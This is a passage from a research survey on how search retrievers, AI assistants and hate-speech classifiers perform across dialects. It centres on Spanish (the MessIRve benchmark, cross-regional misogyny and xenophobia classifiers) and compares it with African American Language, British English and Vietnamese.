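For the last system, the team trained E5-large for two passes through the data, which took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. For each question they supplied the right paragraph and seven *hard negatives*, paragraphs that BM25 ranked highly but that Google had not chosen. The systems scored as follows on the full test set:

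| System | nDCG@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | .179 | .558 |
| MIRACL-mdpr-es | .284 | .658 |
| E5-large | .463 | .865 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | .476 | .916 |
| E5-large, fine-tuned on MessIRve | .491 | .887 |

BM25 came last in every country. It failed to place the labelled paragraph among the first 100 results for 44% of the questions, compared with 8% for OpenAI's model. Matching words evidently works poorly for these questions, which are short and often colloquial. The encoder fine-tuned specifically for Spanish did much worse than the two larger general models, so the fine-tuning did not make up for the encoder's other disadvantages.

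The fine-tuned model had the best nDCG@10 in every country, although OpenAI's model returned more of the labelled paragraphs in its first 100 results. The fine-tuned model's gain over the original E5-large was .028. Some of that gain may come from learning which kind of paragraph Google tends to pick, since the same process produced the training and test labels. A few of the hard negatives may also have been good answers that Google didn't pick.

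The improvement didn't carry over to other Spanish tests. The team also ran the open systems on five older datasets, and the fine-tuned model did best only on MessIRve:

| Dataset | Test questions | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| mMARCO | 6,979 | Bing queries in English, machine-translated |
| SQAC | 1,908 | annotators who wrote questions about passages they had read |
| MIRACL | 1,515 | annotators who wrote questions from Wikipedia paragraphs |
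| Multi-EuP | 633 | topics of European Parliament debates |
| PRES | 167 | health questions |

BM25 did well on SQAC, Multi-EuP and PRES. This is not surprising for SQAC, because its annotators had the passage in front of them and could easily reuse its words, even though their instructions encouraged synonyms. Search engine users don't have the passage in front of them, so tests like SQAC probably understate how often regional wording differs from the wording of the right page.

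A translated test also keeps the topics of the original. About 4.7% of mMARCO's questions belong to a group about US counties and towns, compared with 0.3% in MessIRve. One mMARCO question is about which team the American football player Michael Sam plays for, while one in MessIRve is about the Colombian footballer James Rodríguez. An encoder could do well on mMARCO without handling much of what people in Bogotá search for.

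### The pattern by country

The dense systems all scored highest on the questions from Bolivia and Guatemala and lowest on those from Argentina and Mexico. Valentini and colleagues published the country scores only as a chart, so the exact gaps are not available. In the first version of *MessIRve*, Valentini, Cotik and colleagues (2024) tested three dense systems on an earlier release of the data and found the same countries highest and lowest. Most of the questions are probably the same in both releases, so this isn't independent confirmation.

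Spain is at neither extreme, so the pattern doesn't fit a simple advantage for Spain. It also doesn't fit the idea that an encoder does best on countries with a lot of web text. Argentina, Mexico and Chile supply most of the Latin American documents in CEREAL, but two of the three are at the bottom here.

Results differ for generative models that answer questions from memory. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), every model tested did better on questions drawn from Spain than on questions about Latin America. Poor knowledge of a country may hurt performance less in a search test, because the answer is already in the index and the encoder only has to match it to the question.

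None of this shows that Bolivian Spanish is easy for encoders, because questions from different countries also differ in topic. Valentini and colleagues listed the six words most typical of each country's questions, compared with the full set. They present them as a sign of dialectal diversity, but nearly all of the 126 words are names or subjects that people in the country ask about:

| Country | Most distinctive words |
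|---|---|
| Argentina | *antula, 1982, cuit, pampita, renga, rivadavia* |
| Mexico | *maluma, decanato, redactaron, kilataje, kumbia, checar* |
| Spain | *croquetas, declinaciones, protestan, supervivientes, naiara, euskera* |
| Bolivia | *samaipata, bulo, pagador, willka, katari, evo* |
| Puerto Rico | *decadron, scan, micoplasma, coqui, baclofen, mycoplasma* |

*Checar*, the Mexican word for "to check", is the clearest case of everyday regional vocabulary in the list. The list also includes CUIT, Argentina's tax number; Samaipata, a Bolivian town; and the medicines decadron and baclofen.

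The published examples do include questions and answers with mismatched words that BM25 can't connect, though not the classic kind of mismatch. One question from Ecuador is about which region the *montubios* come from, but the Wikipedia article on this rural people uses the spelling *montuvio*. (Spanish speakers pronounce *b* and *v* alike.) One from Puerto Rico is about what injectable Decadron does, but the answer is in an article that uses the drug's generic name, *dexametasona*.

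A researcher could remove much of the effect of topic by calculating every country's score with the same mix of topics:

adjusted score of country c = Σ_k w_k · S_ck

Here S_ck is the country's score on topic *k*, and w_k is that topic's share across all countries. The data for this are already public in Spanish Info Retrieval's *messirve* dataset on Hugging Face, which has a separate folder for each country and a licence for non-commercial use. Removing the questions that several countries share would also make any remaining differences easier to see.

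### Chance and missing labels

Valentini and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals or significance tests, and argue that the size of the dataset makes the scores reliable. A rough calculation supports them on this point. The score for one question lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. Questions about the same article are not independent, so it is safer to count articles. Bolivia's test set draws on 2,866 articles and Argentina's on 3,498, which gives the difference between the two countries a 95% margin of at most

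1.96 × √(0.25/2,866 + 0.25/3,498) ≈ 0.025

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 0.05 in nDCG@10 between two countries, but it could explain small differences in the middle of the ranking.

Errors in the labels are a bigger concern. The team examined 30 questions for which OpenAI's model had not placed the labelled paragraph among its first 20 results:

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
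| Other relevant paragraphs had no label | 17 |
| The question was ambiguous | 7 |
| The labelled paragraph was not relevant | 4 |

If these groups don't overlap, at most two of the 30 failures were clear model errors. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share of missing labels is wide, from about 39% to 73%. Even at the lower end, many of the apparent failures would be acceptable answers.

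Missing labels could also distort the country ranking. When Wikipedia has many paragraphs about a country, a question about it is more likely to have several good answers, but Google's snippet supplies only one. This might lower the scores for Argentina and Mexico, which have many editors, and raise those for Guatemala. It doesn't explain why Spain, which has the most editors, isn't at the bottom.

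The scores can also change when the data are revised. On the earlier release, OpenAI's model had an nDCG@10 of .433 and E5-large had .430, a difference of .003, compared with .013 on the later release. E5-large's score rose by .033 between the releases, more than it gained from fine-tuning.

### Questions that never reached the test

MessIRve includes only questions for which Google showed a snippet from Spanish Wikipedia. If a regional word kept Google from showing one, the question was left out. The test may therefore be missing the queries on which regional wording does the most harm. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that, by design, it also can't show that a system outperforms Google.

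Wikipedia also covers only some kinds of question. A Peruvian can look up Dina Boluarte there, but needs a government website to renew a *brevete* and listings of local businesses to find a plumber. Practical searches like these probably contain more everyday regional vocabulary than questions about presidents and volcanoes.

Autocomplete has a similar effect, because it suggests popular queries and leaves out rare ones. The team's openings were nearly all question words, and the few verbs among them were third-person forms such as *puede* ("can"). No opening called for a *tú* or *vos* form. Users could still have typed these forms later in the question, but the method did not look for them.

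Many of the passages' writers are from Spain. Valentini and colleagues obtained the average share of monthly active editors on Spanish Wikipedia by country from 2018 to 2024. The table compares four of these shares with the Instituto Cervantes' speaker numbers.

| Country | Share of active editors | Native speakers (millions) | Editor share per 10 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 28.1% | 47.3 | 5.9 points |
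| Argentina | 13.1% | 46.9 | 2.8 points |
| Colombia | 7.4% | 52.1 | 1.4 points |
| Mexico | 12.4% | 130.0 | 1.0 points |

Spain has about six times as many active editors per speaker as Mexico. Chile has 8.0% of the editors, Peru 6.3%, Bolivia 1.1% and Guatemala less than 1%. These shares measure where editors live, not which words they use, and editors from several countries may work on the same article. Still, a page on an everyday object is more likely to use Spain's word for it than Spain's share of speakers would suggest, which would put many Latin American queries at a disadvantage in lexical retrieval.

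The effect on MessIRve's country scores is unclear. Bolivia and Guatemala have few editors but the highest scores. Since most of the distinctive words are names, which are the same in every variety, the editors' vocabulary may matter little for this test's questions.

### What a paired Spanish test would need

MessIRve appears to be the only Spanish search test that reports scores by country, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use the same queries written in two varieties of Spanish. The standard Spanish ranking, listed in Embeddings Benchmark's *Available Benchmarks*, has sixteen tasks, five of them for retrieval. It does not include MessIRve or specify countries.

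A paired test would run two versions of each question, such as *requisitos para brevete* and *requisitos para carné de conducir*, against the same passages.

The database of regional words that Kawasaki used to test chat models would be a good starting point. A researcher could pick the concepts for which two countries use different words. People from both countries would then have to write or check the questions, because the database has errors, such as the missing Chilean *auto*, and a word in isolation doesn't show how people would phrase a search.

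Translation software could produce the two versions more cheaply. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues trained separate models to translate into Peninsular and Latin American Spanish, so both could come from a single English question. But the Latin American model was trained on neutral text and would probably produce *licencia de conducir* rather than *brevete*.

The test would also need a control for rewording, because any change to a query moves some passages up or down the ranking, even a change from one standard phrase to another. Researchers should paraphrase each question within the same variety and count as a dialect effect only the loss beyond what the paraphrase causes.

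Varying the passages as well would separate poor understanding of Peruvian words from a mismatch in wording. Suppose that researchers have every relevant passage in two versions and obtain these invented nDCG@10 scores:

| | Passages in Peninsular wording | Passages in Peruvian wording |
|---|---|---|
| Peninsular queries | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Peruvian queries | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Peninsular queries average 0.625 and Peruvian ones 0.525, which suggests the encoder is weaker on Peruvian queries. Queries average 0.65 when their variety matches that of the passage and 0.50 when it doesn't. More training on Peruvian text might reduce both gaps, while adding Peruvian pages to the index would mainly reduce the second.

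For realistic results, the index should include government sites, clinics and shops as well as an encyclopedia. Judges from both countries should read the top results from several lexical and dense systems, so that the test doesn't depend on one search engine's choice of a single answer.

The number of questions depends on how much the two versions' scores differ from pair to pair. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.35, a test needs

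n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.35 / 0.03 ]² ≈ 1,070

pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.03. Comparing Spain with each of 20 other countries would take over 21,000 pairs, so a first study would probably have to choose a few countries. Voseo and vocabulary differ between them in useful ways: Argentina has voseo and a lot of web text, Nicaragua has voseo and very little, and Peru mostly uses *tú* and has a distinctive vocabulary.

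Natural questions would still be useful alongside paired ones. In an English test on health questions, *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) found that the gap between two varieties was about 1.7 times as large for natural questions as for paired versions of the same question. MessIRve could supply natural questions for a similar comparison in Spanish, once researchers separate its regional questions from the many that several countries share.

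## Search with dialect questions in English and other languages

Paired search tests exist for English dialects but not for Spanish ones. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and two colleagues at Columbia University tested six retrievers on the same health questions in African American Language (AAL) and in White Mainstream English. All six ranked the right answer lower for AAL, though it is less clear how much of the loss comes from the dialect itself.

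### Health questions in two varieties

The questions come from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients describe a problem and a doctor replies. The index held 112,165 doctors' replies, and for each question a retriever had to find the reply the patient had received.

For the paired test, the team took 4,999 questions that a classifier had labelled mainstream English and used software to make three AAL versions of each. One program, a forerunner of Multi-VALUE, changed the grammar. Another respelled words to suggest AAL pronunciation, such as *docta* for *doctor*. The natural test used 647 questions that the classifier had labelled AAL and 659 it had labelled mainstream, all from different patients.

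Five of the six retrievers are dense, and the sixth is BM25. Among the dense retrievers, BGE-large is fairly small, with 0.3 billion parameters. Qwen3-Embedding, Llama-Nemotron and Octen have about eight billion each, and the size of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large is not public. The middle columns of the table show how much lower MRR was for AAL. The last column shows how much MRR rose when GPT-5-mini translated the natural AAL questions into mainstream English.

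| Retriever | Gap, paired questions | Gap, natural questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

An MRR gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place for one question in ten. All the paired gaps are statistically significant, as are all the natural ones except BGE-large's. The underlying scores appear only in a chart, so the relative gaps are not available.

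The ratio between the natural and paired gaps averages 1.7, but it ranges from 0.7 for BGE-large to 3.3 for Qwen3-Embedding. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the 1.7 ratio as a tendency for all the retrievers.

### Why the two tests differ

The paired gaps are probably too large, as the team itself says, because some of the loss may come from questions that the software garbled. It made mistakes that no AAL speaker would make, turning "I have a problem with my gum" into "She have a problem with for me gum" and, in other questions, "I'm" into *Shems* and "might" into *mat*. AAL speakers had checked both programs on other kinds of text, but nobody repeated the check on the health questions.

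The natural questions contain no invented dialect, but the two groups of patients asked about different things. The words most typical of the AAL group include *she*, *her*, *periods* and *baby*, which reflect topic rather than dialect. The AAL questions were also shorter, with a median of 309 characters against 358 for the other group.

The classifier's labels are doubtful too. It was trained on tweets, and one question it labelled mainstream contains "front toths". The AAL group includes "bipolar type 2 can be cure?", which looks more like a learner's English. If the group contains many such questions, the natural gap partly measures how retrievers handle learners' English.

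Translation gives a better estimate of how dialect affects real questions, because the patient, the complaint and the right reply stay the same. It helped BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25, but made no significant difference to the other three. It was only a partial remedy, closing about half of Llama-Nemotron's gap and somewhat more than half of BM25's. It nearly closed BGE-large's gap, but that gap was not significant to begin with. Adding words can work better than replacing them. For German, *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) reports that adding dialect spellings to queries improved BM25 in all five dialects tested.

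The result also suggests that dialect wording explains little of the natural gap for the three retrievers that gained nothing from translation. Qwen3-Embedding's natural gap is 0.077, and the 95% interval for its gain from translation reaches only 0.010, about an eighth of the gap. The rest must come from something translation left unchanged, such as the topic of the question, or from damage that translation did.

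GPT-5-mini may have dropped or added medical details when translating the questions, and language models often misread AAL, so a small loss of content could have hidden a small gain from standard wording. Still, in an appendix, Tang and colleagues use the translation test to estimate that the dialect penalty for the stronger encoders is at most 0.015. This estimate fits their data better than the main text's claim that dialect by itself causes the disparity. Their evidence for a dialect effect on real questions is good for Llama-Nemotron and BM25, fair for BGE-large and weak for the others.

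Like MessIRve, the test counts only one answer per question as right. The true loss to patients could therefore be smaller than the MRR gap, or larger if the replies ranked above that answer are bad.

### Controlling for vocabulary

A retriever could rank AAL questions lower simply because they share fewer words with the doctors' replies. To test this, the team gave each word a score for how much more often it occurs in one variety's questions than in the other's, and added up the scores of the words in each question. They then fitted a line through the pairs:

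Δ = α + β (lex_WME − lex_AAL) + ε

Here Δ is the loss in reciprocal rank for one pair, lex_WME and lex_AAL are the summed word scores of its two versions, and ε is the part of the loss the line does not explain. The slope β is how much the loss grows with the difference in vocabulary. The intercept α is the predicted loss when the two versions use equally typical words.

For the six retrievers, α lies between 0.021 and 0.047, nearly as large as the raw gaps. No slope differs detectably from zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that the retrievers respond to something beyond vocabulary.

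The BM25 results are a problem for this conclusion. BM25 compares only words, so its entire loss must come from changed words, yet its gap is 0.024 both before and after the control. Because the control leaves this purely lexical effect unchanged, it can't show that the dense retrievers' losses are not lexical. The control probably fails because the summed score measures how typical of AAL a question's words are, while retrieval depends on whether the important words, such as *hemodialysis*, are kept. The intercept also describes pairs with no difference in word scores, which are very rare in the data. The average difference is 574 with a standard deviation of 370, so these pairs are about one and a half standard deviations from the average.

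A second analysis tested whether the embeddings contain information about dialect. The team trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to tell the AAL questions from the mainstream ones using the vectors inside the four open dense retrievers. The probes reached an F1 of about 0.99. At most layers they also did better than a probe given only the initial word-piece vectors, before the surrounding text changes them.

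This is a precondition for a dialect effect but does not prove one. An encoder can represent which variety a question is written in without ranking its answers any lower. The probes used the software's rewrites, so they could also have learned to recognise *Shems*.

### Spelling, typing errors and synonyms

Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2023) ran an earlier test of regional differences with British and American English, which have similar prestige. In *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models*, they first counted spellings such as *colour* and *color* in two datasets used to train encoders. Among documents that followed only one convention, 78% in MS MARCO and 70% in C4 used American spelling.

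They then took 173 MS MARCO queries with British spellings and 1,672 with American ones, and used software to convert the queries, the documents or both to one spelling convention. The table shows MRR over the first ten results for BM25 and for TaS-B, a dense retriever.

| Queries | Retriever | Ordinary index | Documents in the query's spelling | Query and documents in opposite spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
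| British | BM25 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.067 |
| British | TaS-B | 0.327 | 0.311 | 0.242 |
| American | BM25 | 0.189 | 0.192 | 0.101 |
| American | TaS-B | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.279 |

In an ordinary index, which mixes British and American spellings, the dense retriever did about as well on British queries as on American ones. Converting British queries and all the documents to American spelling changed little. British spelling therefore did no measurable harm by itself, although it supplied only about a quarter of the training text. Scores fell when no document shared the query's spelling. On British queries, BM25 lost 64% of the score it had when the spellings matched, while TaS-B lost 22%.

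Newer dense retrievers cope better with unfamiliar spellings, although the evidence concerns typing errors. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared two conventional encoders with six retrievers built from large generative models. They introduced a single error into one keyword of each query and measured the relative fall in nDCG@10. On MS MARCO the falls were:

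- about 42% for Contriever, an older encoder
- 17% for BGE-M3, a newer encoder
- 6 to 12% for Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose retrievers built from generative models
- about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, also built from generative models but tuned for queries that need reasoning

A model's age is therefore not the only factor. Li and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of noisy web text makes a retriever more tolerant of odd spellings, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model trained on many carelessly written comments might also handle *xq* for *porque* better.

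Newer models did not have the same advantage with synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every retriever's performance on MS MARCO by 22 to 27%. That figure is too high for good synonyms, because some of the replacements were poor. In a question about a phone's release date, for example, the software changed "come out" to "arriving out". Still, the result suggests that tolerance of misspellings does not extend to different words for the same thing, which is the problem regional vocabulary poses.

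Paraphrasing also lowered scores more when queries were short. The drop was 13 to 20% on MS MARCO, whose queries average six words, but only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose queries average 17.6 words. In a long question, the remaining words make up for the changed one.

A question's style can also make search worse. *Out of Style* (2025) varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of questions put to systems that search before they answer. Both the search and the answers got worse, even with a reranking step. The study left dialect for future work, but people tend to use regional forms in informal writing, so a natural dialect question may get worse results because of both its dialect and its informal style.

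### Similar vectors and different ranks

Such losses are compatible with the cosines above 0.98 that Yang measured for rule-made dialect versions, as the apricot example showed. A little geometry shows how large the effect can be. Let *q* and *q′* be the embeddings of one question in two varieties, both scaled to length 1. The distance between them is

|q′ − q| = √(2 (1 − cos(q, q′)))

For a cosine of 0.98 this is 0.2. Changing the question from *q* to *q′* changes passage *p₁*'s lead in cosine over passage *p₂* by

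(q′ − q) · (p₁ − p₂)

Two passages on the same subject might have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which puts them about 0.45 apart. The right passage's lead over the other can then change by at most 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, so in the worst case a passage that scores within 0.09 of the right one can overtake it.

The usual change is much smaller. BGE-large's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would typically change the lead by about 0.09/√1,024, or 0.003, and only near ties would swap places. A rewording does the most harm when it moves the question towards a competing subject. This can happen when an encoder encodes a noun with the wrong meaning, such as "goats" for the Chilean *cabritas* ("popcorn"), but probably not when only a few verb endings change.

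The effect of a shift also depends on how many similar replies the index contains. If hundreds of replies about sore gums are nearly tied, even a small shift can push the right one down several places, but the same shift would change nothing if the index had only one reply on the subject.

Cosine scales also differ between encoders. When Tang and colleagues compared questions about unrelated news stories, the average cosine ranged from 0.20 to 0.63 depending on the retriever. A high score for two versions of one question is less reassuring when unrelated questions average 0.63. Li and colleagues found that an encoder's average cosine between texts was the clearest sign of how vulnerable it was to changes in wording. But training an encoder to spread its texts more evenly gave no consistent improvement.

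Yang's encoder, EmbeddingGemma, is not among the six encoders in the health study. A direct check would measure both similarity and rank for the same questions in the same encoder.

### Email assistants

Many people now use retrievers through assistants that search and then answer or act. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on requests in four varieties of English. They rewrote the requests with Multi-VALUE at its maximum setting, which applies documented dialect features as densely as possible, and call this a deliberate worst case. The software left names, times and addresses unchanged, and a language model checked that each request kept its meaning.

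The first benchmark, EnronQA, has 400 questions about people's own emails. The other two measure whether an assistant carries out office tasks correctly with software tools. The table shows the change in points for GPT-5.6 Terra, the main model in the study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Variety | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the original wording | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
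| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The average fell on all three benchmarks, but only seven of the twelve differences are significant, without correction for the number of comparisons. Black South African English showed no loss on ToolTalk. Another model, Kimi K2.6, had no significant dialect loss in any of the eight comparisons for which it has results. Indirect requests, in which users hint at what they want, did more harm than dialect, lowering scores by 22.4 points on ToolTalk and 10.7 on WorkBench.

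On EnronQA, search can be measured separately from answering. Across the four varieties, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions with the right email in the first five results fell by only 0.9 points. The model often had the right email and still answered wrongly. Improving only the encoder would leave most of this loss in place.

The loss in retrieval was small partly because the search was easy. Each search covered one person's inbox, with a median of 273 emails, so there were few wrong emails to retrieve. The retriever, SPLADE, matches weighted words, including related words that it adds itself, so it is closer to lexical retrieval than the dense encoders in the health study are. The loss would probably be larger on a public search engine with millions of pages.

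### Vietnamese and other languages

Tran and colleagues tested chat models rather than search, but their Vietnamese results show which varieties are at a disadvantage. Rewrites in the northern variety raised the average score by 0.4 points, while those in the variety spoken around Hue lowered it by 6.2. Written standard Vietnamese is closest to the northern variety. Under a small reference model, the northern rewrites had slightly lower perplexity than the standard originals, while the perplexity of the Hue rewrites was more than three times as high.

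The southern variety, which includes the speech of Ho Chi Minh City, lies between the two. Its scores fell by an average of 1.8 points, so a variety can differ somewhat from the written standard with only a small drop in scores.

The strength of the model mattered even more on the question-answering task. On questions rewritten in the dialect of Nghe An and Ha Tinh, in the north of central Vietnam, Mistral 7B fell from 54.3 to 30.5, while GPT-4o rose from 83.2 to 86.2. Averaged over the six dialect groups, GPT-4o scored 83.7, about the same as on the standard questions. The task has few questions, so GPT-4o's three-point rise may be chance, but the contrast with Mistral is too large to be. This contrast resembles the one in the health study, where some retrievers gained a lot from translation and others nothing.

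Evidence on search in other languages is thinner. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farm advice in Bengali, a dense retriever found 97% of the relevant documents in its first ten results for formal safety questions but only 9% for farmers' colloquial ones. The questions differed in more than register or dialect, because the farmers described symptoms and the system had to work out the cause, while the safety questions named the subject to search for. BM25's performance varied less between the two types of question.

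For Chinese, *Towards Comprehensive Semantic Speech Embeddings for Chinese Dialects* (2026) tested whether a spoken sentence in one dialect could retrieve its equivalent in another. The team compared speech with speech because, they report, no strong text embeddings cover the dialects comprehensively. Their recordings are of older men reading up to 50 set sentences, so they provide little evidence about typed queries. For Arabic, *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) puts exam questions into dialect, but it tests language models' answers rather than search results.

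### What carries over to Spanish

AAL differs most clearly from the national standards of Spanish in the amount of text available. AAL made up at most 0.18% of the documents in the English corpora that Deas and colleagues measured. In the Spanish part of MADLAD-400, by a cautious count, at least a quarter of the documents were in Latin American Spanish. In this respect, British English may be a better comparison for Mexican or Argentine Spanish than AAL, and the retrievers that Chari and colleagues tested handled British queries well.

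A dialect's status affects which pages a query in that dialect can match. Schools, ministries and newspapers in Mexico publish in Mexican Spanish, so a query in Mexican Spanish can often match pages in the same dialect. An AAL speaker asking a question on a health website depends on replies in mainstream English, so the question and the answer are nearly always in different dialects. Mexican users would be closer to this situation if most of the good pages on a subject came from Spain, which is more likely for an encyclopedia than for local news.

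Vocabulary differences put Spanish dialect questions at a disadvantage. *Colour* and *color* share most of their letters, and the AAL rewrites in the health study kept most of the medical terms. But *palomitas* and *canguil*, two Spanish words for popcorn, have nothing in common that a tokenizer or BM25 could use. The closest English evidence for this kind of difference is the synonym test, in which every retriever, including the newest, lost at least a fifth of its score.

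Search queries are also shorter than the mainstream questions in the paired health test, which average 437 characters, enough to describe a problem in several ways. In the query *cómo renovar mi brevete*, only one word names the document, so a modest gap on long English questions does not imply a modest gap on short Spanish searches.

Spanish written as it is spoken in Tenerife or the Dominican Republic is closer to AAL than other Spanish is, because schools correct its forms and edited texts rarely include them. Some of the lowest scores in the Spanish inference test by Bengoetxea and colleagues were on these spellings. The AAL results are therefore a reasonable warning that search may work less well for such text, especially with lexical retrieval and weaker encoders. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did no better when software translated AAL into mainstream English, but its training data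 may have included far less informal Caribbean Spanish than AAL.

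## Hate-speech classifiers across varieties of Spanish

The evidence for Spanish is more direct for moderation than for search, because researchers have trained classifiers on posts from some countries and tested them on posts from others.

### From encoder to classifier

Developers turn an encoder into a classifier by adding a layer that multiplies the post's vector *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability that the post is harmful:

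p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The layer learns from posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. As in pretraining, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, here the post's label. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and usually the encoder too. If the platform lowers the threshold for flagging posts, it catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts.

Such classifiers tend to lean on particular words. Posts are short, so a single insult may be the only clue. Dataset builders also usually find posts by keyword, because hateful posts are rare in a random sample, and this ties the labels to certain words. When a word is the only clue, training pushes p towards the share of harmful posts among the training posts that contain it. In terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p), Bayes' rule gives

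odds(harmful | word) = odds(harmful) × P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)

Argentine friends use the insult *boludo* to mean "mate". Suppose that 14% of the training posts are harmful, and that the word occurs in 4% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The word then raises the odds that a post is harmful from 0.16 to 1.3, which is a probability of 0.57. In Buenos Aires it might occur in 4% of harmful and harmless posts alike, in which case the probability should stay at 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag friendly Argentine comments that contain the word.

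Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023), in *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, ran two misogyny classifiers on a tweet that calls a woman *tonta* ("stupid"). The classifier trained on tweets from Spain gave a 0.999 probability of misogyny, while the one trained on Latin American tweets gave 0.018. Using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's output, they found that *tonta* strongly raised the first score and had almost no effect on the second. They explain that the insult is much harsher in Spain. This single example doesn't show how often such differences affect classification.

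### One word in two countries

| Word | Harmless use | Insulting use |
|---|---|---|
| *fregar* | to annoy or to have fun (Ecuador) | to scrub, as in telling a woman to go home and scrub (Spain) |
| *trola* | a lie (Spain) | a coarse insult for a woman (Argentina, Uruguay) |
| *pendejo* | a youngster (Argentina) | an idiot (Mexico) |
| *marica* | "mate", between friends (Colombia) | a homophobic insult (Spain and elsewhere) |

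The first example comes from Castillo-López and colleagues, and the second from *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2024).

A classifier trained only on posts from Spain could produce a false positive when an Ecuadorian writes *anda a tu casa a fregar* ("go home and have some fun") to a friend, because similar training posts told women to do the dishes. It could produce a false negative when an Argentine insults a woman with *trola*, because Spaniards use the word for a lie. A classifier trained only on Argentine posts could make the opposite mistake and flag a Spaniard who writes *menuda trola* ("what a lie") about a politician's speech.

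Some of these messages have no correct label unless the labeller knows where the writer and readers live. An encoder that receives only the text lacks this information, however much regional text it was trained on. The platform often has it, because accounts usually list a location.

### Training in one region and testing in the other

Castillo-López and colleagues found no Spanish-language tweets about immigrants that were already labeled by variety, so they collected 4,000, of which 2,500 were from Spain and 1,500 from Latin America. The tweets from Spain came from within 520 km of Madrid, and those from Latin America from within 1,200 km of a point in southern Ecuador, an area that includes Lima and Bogotá but not Venezuela.

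Two native speakers from Latin America labelled each tweet as xenophobic, not xenophobic or ambiguous. A third, also Latin American, settled disagreements and ambiguous cases without seeing the earlier labels. They judged 554 tweets (13.9%) xenophobic. The first two annotators agreed on 88% of the tweets, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance because most tweets were not xenophobic. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

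The team reused older datasets for a second task, detecting misogyny. In both tasks they trained BETO, the Spanish encoder, on equal numbers of tweets from each region (1,392 for misogyny and 840 for xenophobia). They then tested each classifier on both regions and averaged the macro-F1 over five training runs.

| Test tweets | Trained on Spain | Trained on Latin America | Loss from training on the other region |
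|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, Spain | 89.6 | 71.4 | 18.2 |
| Misogyny, Latin America | 70.5 | 81.8 | 11.3 |
| Xenophobia, Spain | 69.6 | 62.8 | 6.8 |
| Xenophobia, Latin America | 64.9 | 73.3 | 8.4 |

Training on the other region lowered the score in all four comparisons, but the xenophobia results are less certain. Each xenophobia test set has 450 tweets, of which perhaps 60 are xenophobic. The scores of the classifier trained on Latin American tweets also had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across runs on the xenophobia test set from Spain.

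The error counts below (probably from a single run) show which way the classifiers erred.

| Test tweets | False positives, same region → other region | False negatives, same region → other region |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, Spain | 38 → 108 | 37 → 131 |
| Misogyny, Latin America | 68 → 117 | 54 → 93 |
| Xenophobia, Spain | 31 → 13 | 27 → 34 |
| Xenophobia, Latin America | 23 → 32 | 30 → 42 |

For misogyny, false positives and false negatives both rose sharply. If about half of the 746 test tweets from Spain were misogynous, as in the source datasets, the false positive rate rose from about 10% to 29% and the false negative rate from about 10% to 35%. For xenophobia in Spain, the classifier trained on Latin American tweets missed slightly more abuse but flagged fewer harmless tweets, so training on tweets from a different region doesn't always cause over-flagging.

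Of the errors that both misogyny classifiers made on Latin American tweets, 59.5% were false positives, and Castillo-López and colleagues conclude from this that the classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets from the region. But one of the classifiers was trained on Latin American tweets, so a regional mismatch between training and test data can't explain the errors they share.

The team also counted how many of the nouns and adjectives in each test set appeared in the training tweets. Training tweets from the same region covered 45 to 50% of them, and those from the other region covered 36 to 40%. Some of the missing words were regional insults. In the misogyny tweets, *cerda* ("pig") appeared only in those from Spain, and *vieja* (literally "old woman", and a sometimes derogatory Mexican word for any woman) appeared only in those from Latin America.

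They conclude that researchers may need to study each variety separately. For a single classifier that covers all of them, they recommend training on examples from as many varieties as possible. They acknowledge that they treated Latin American Spanish as one variety and that Latin American annotators may have misjudged expressions from Spain. To reduce this risk, they added notes on confusing expressions to the guidelines and chose a third annotator who had lived in Spain.

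### What else differed between the two sets of tweets

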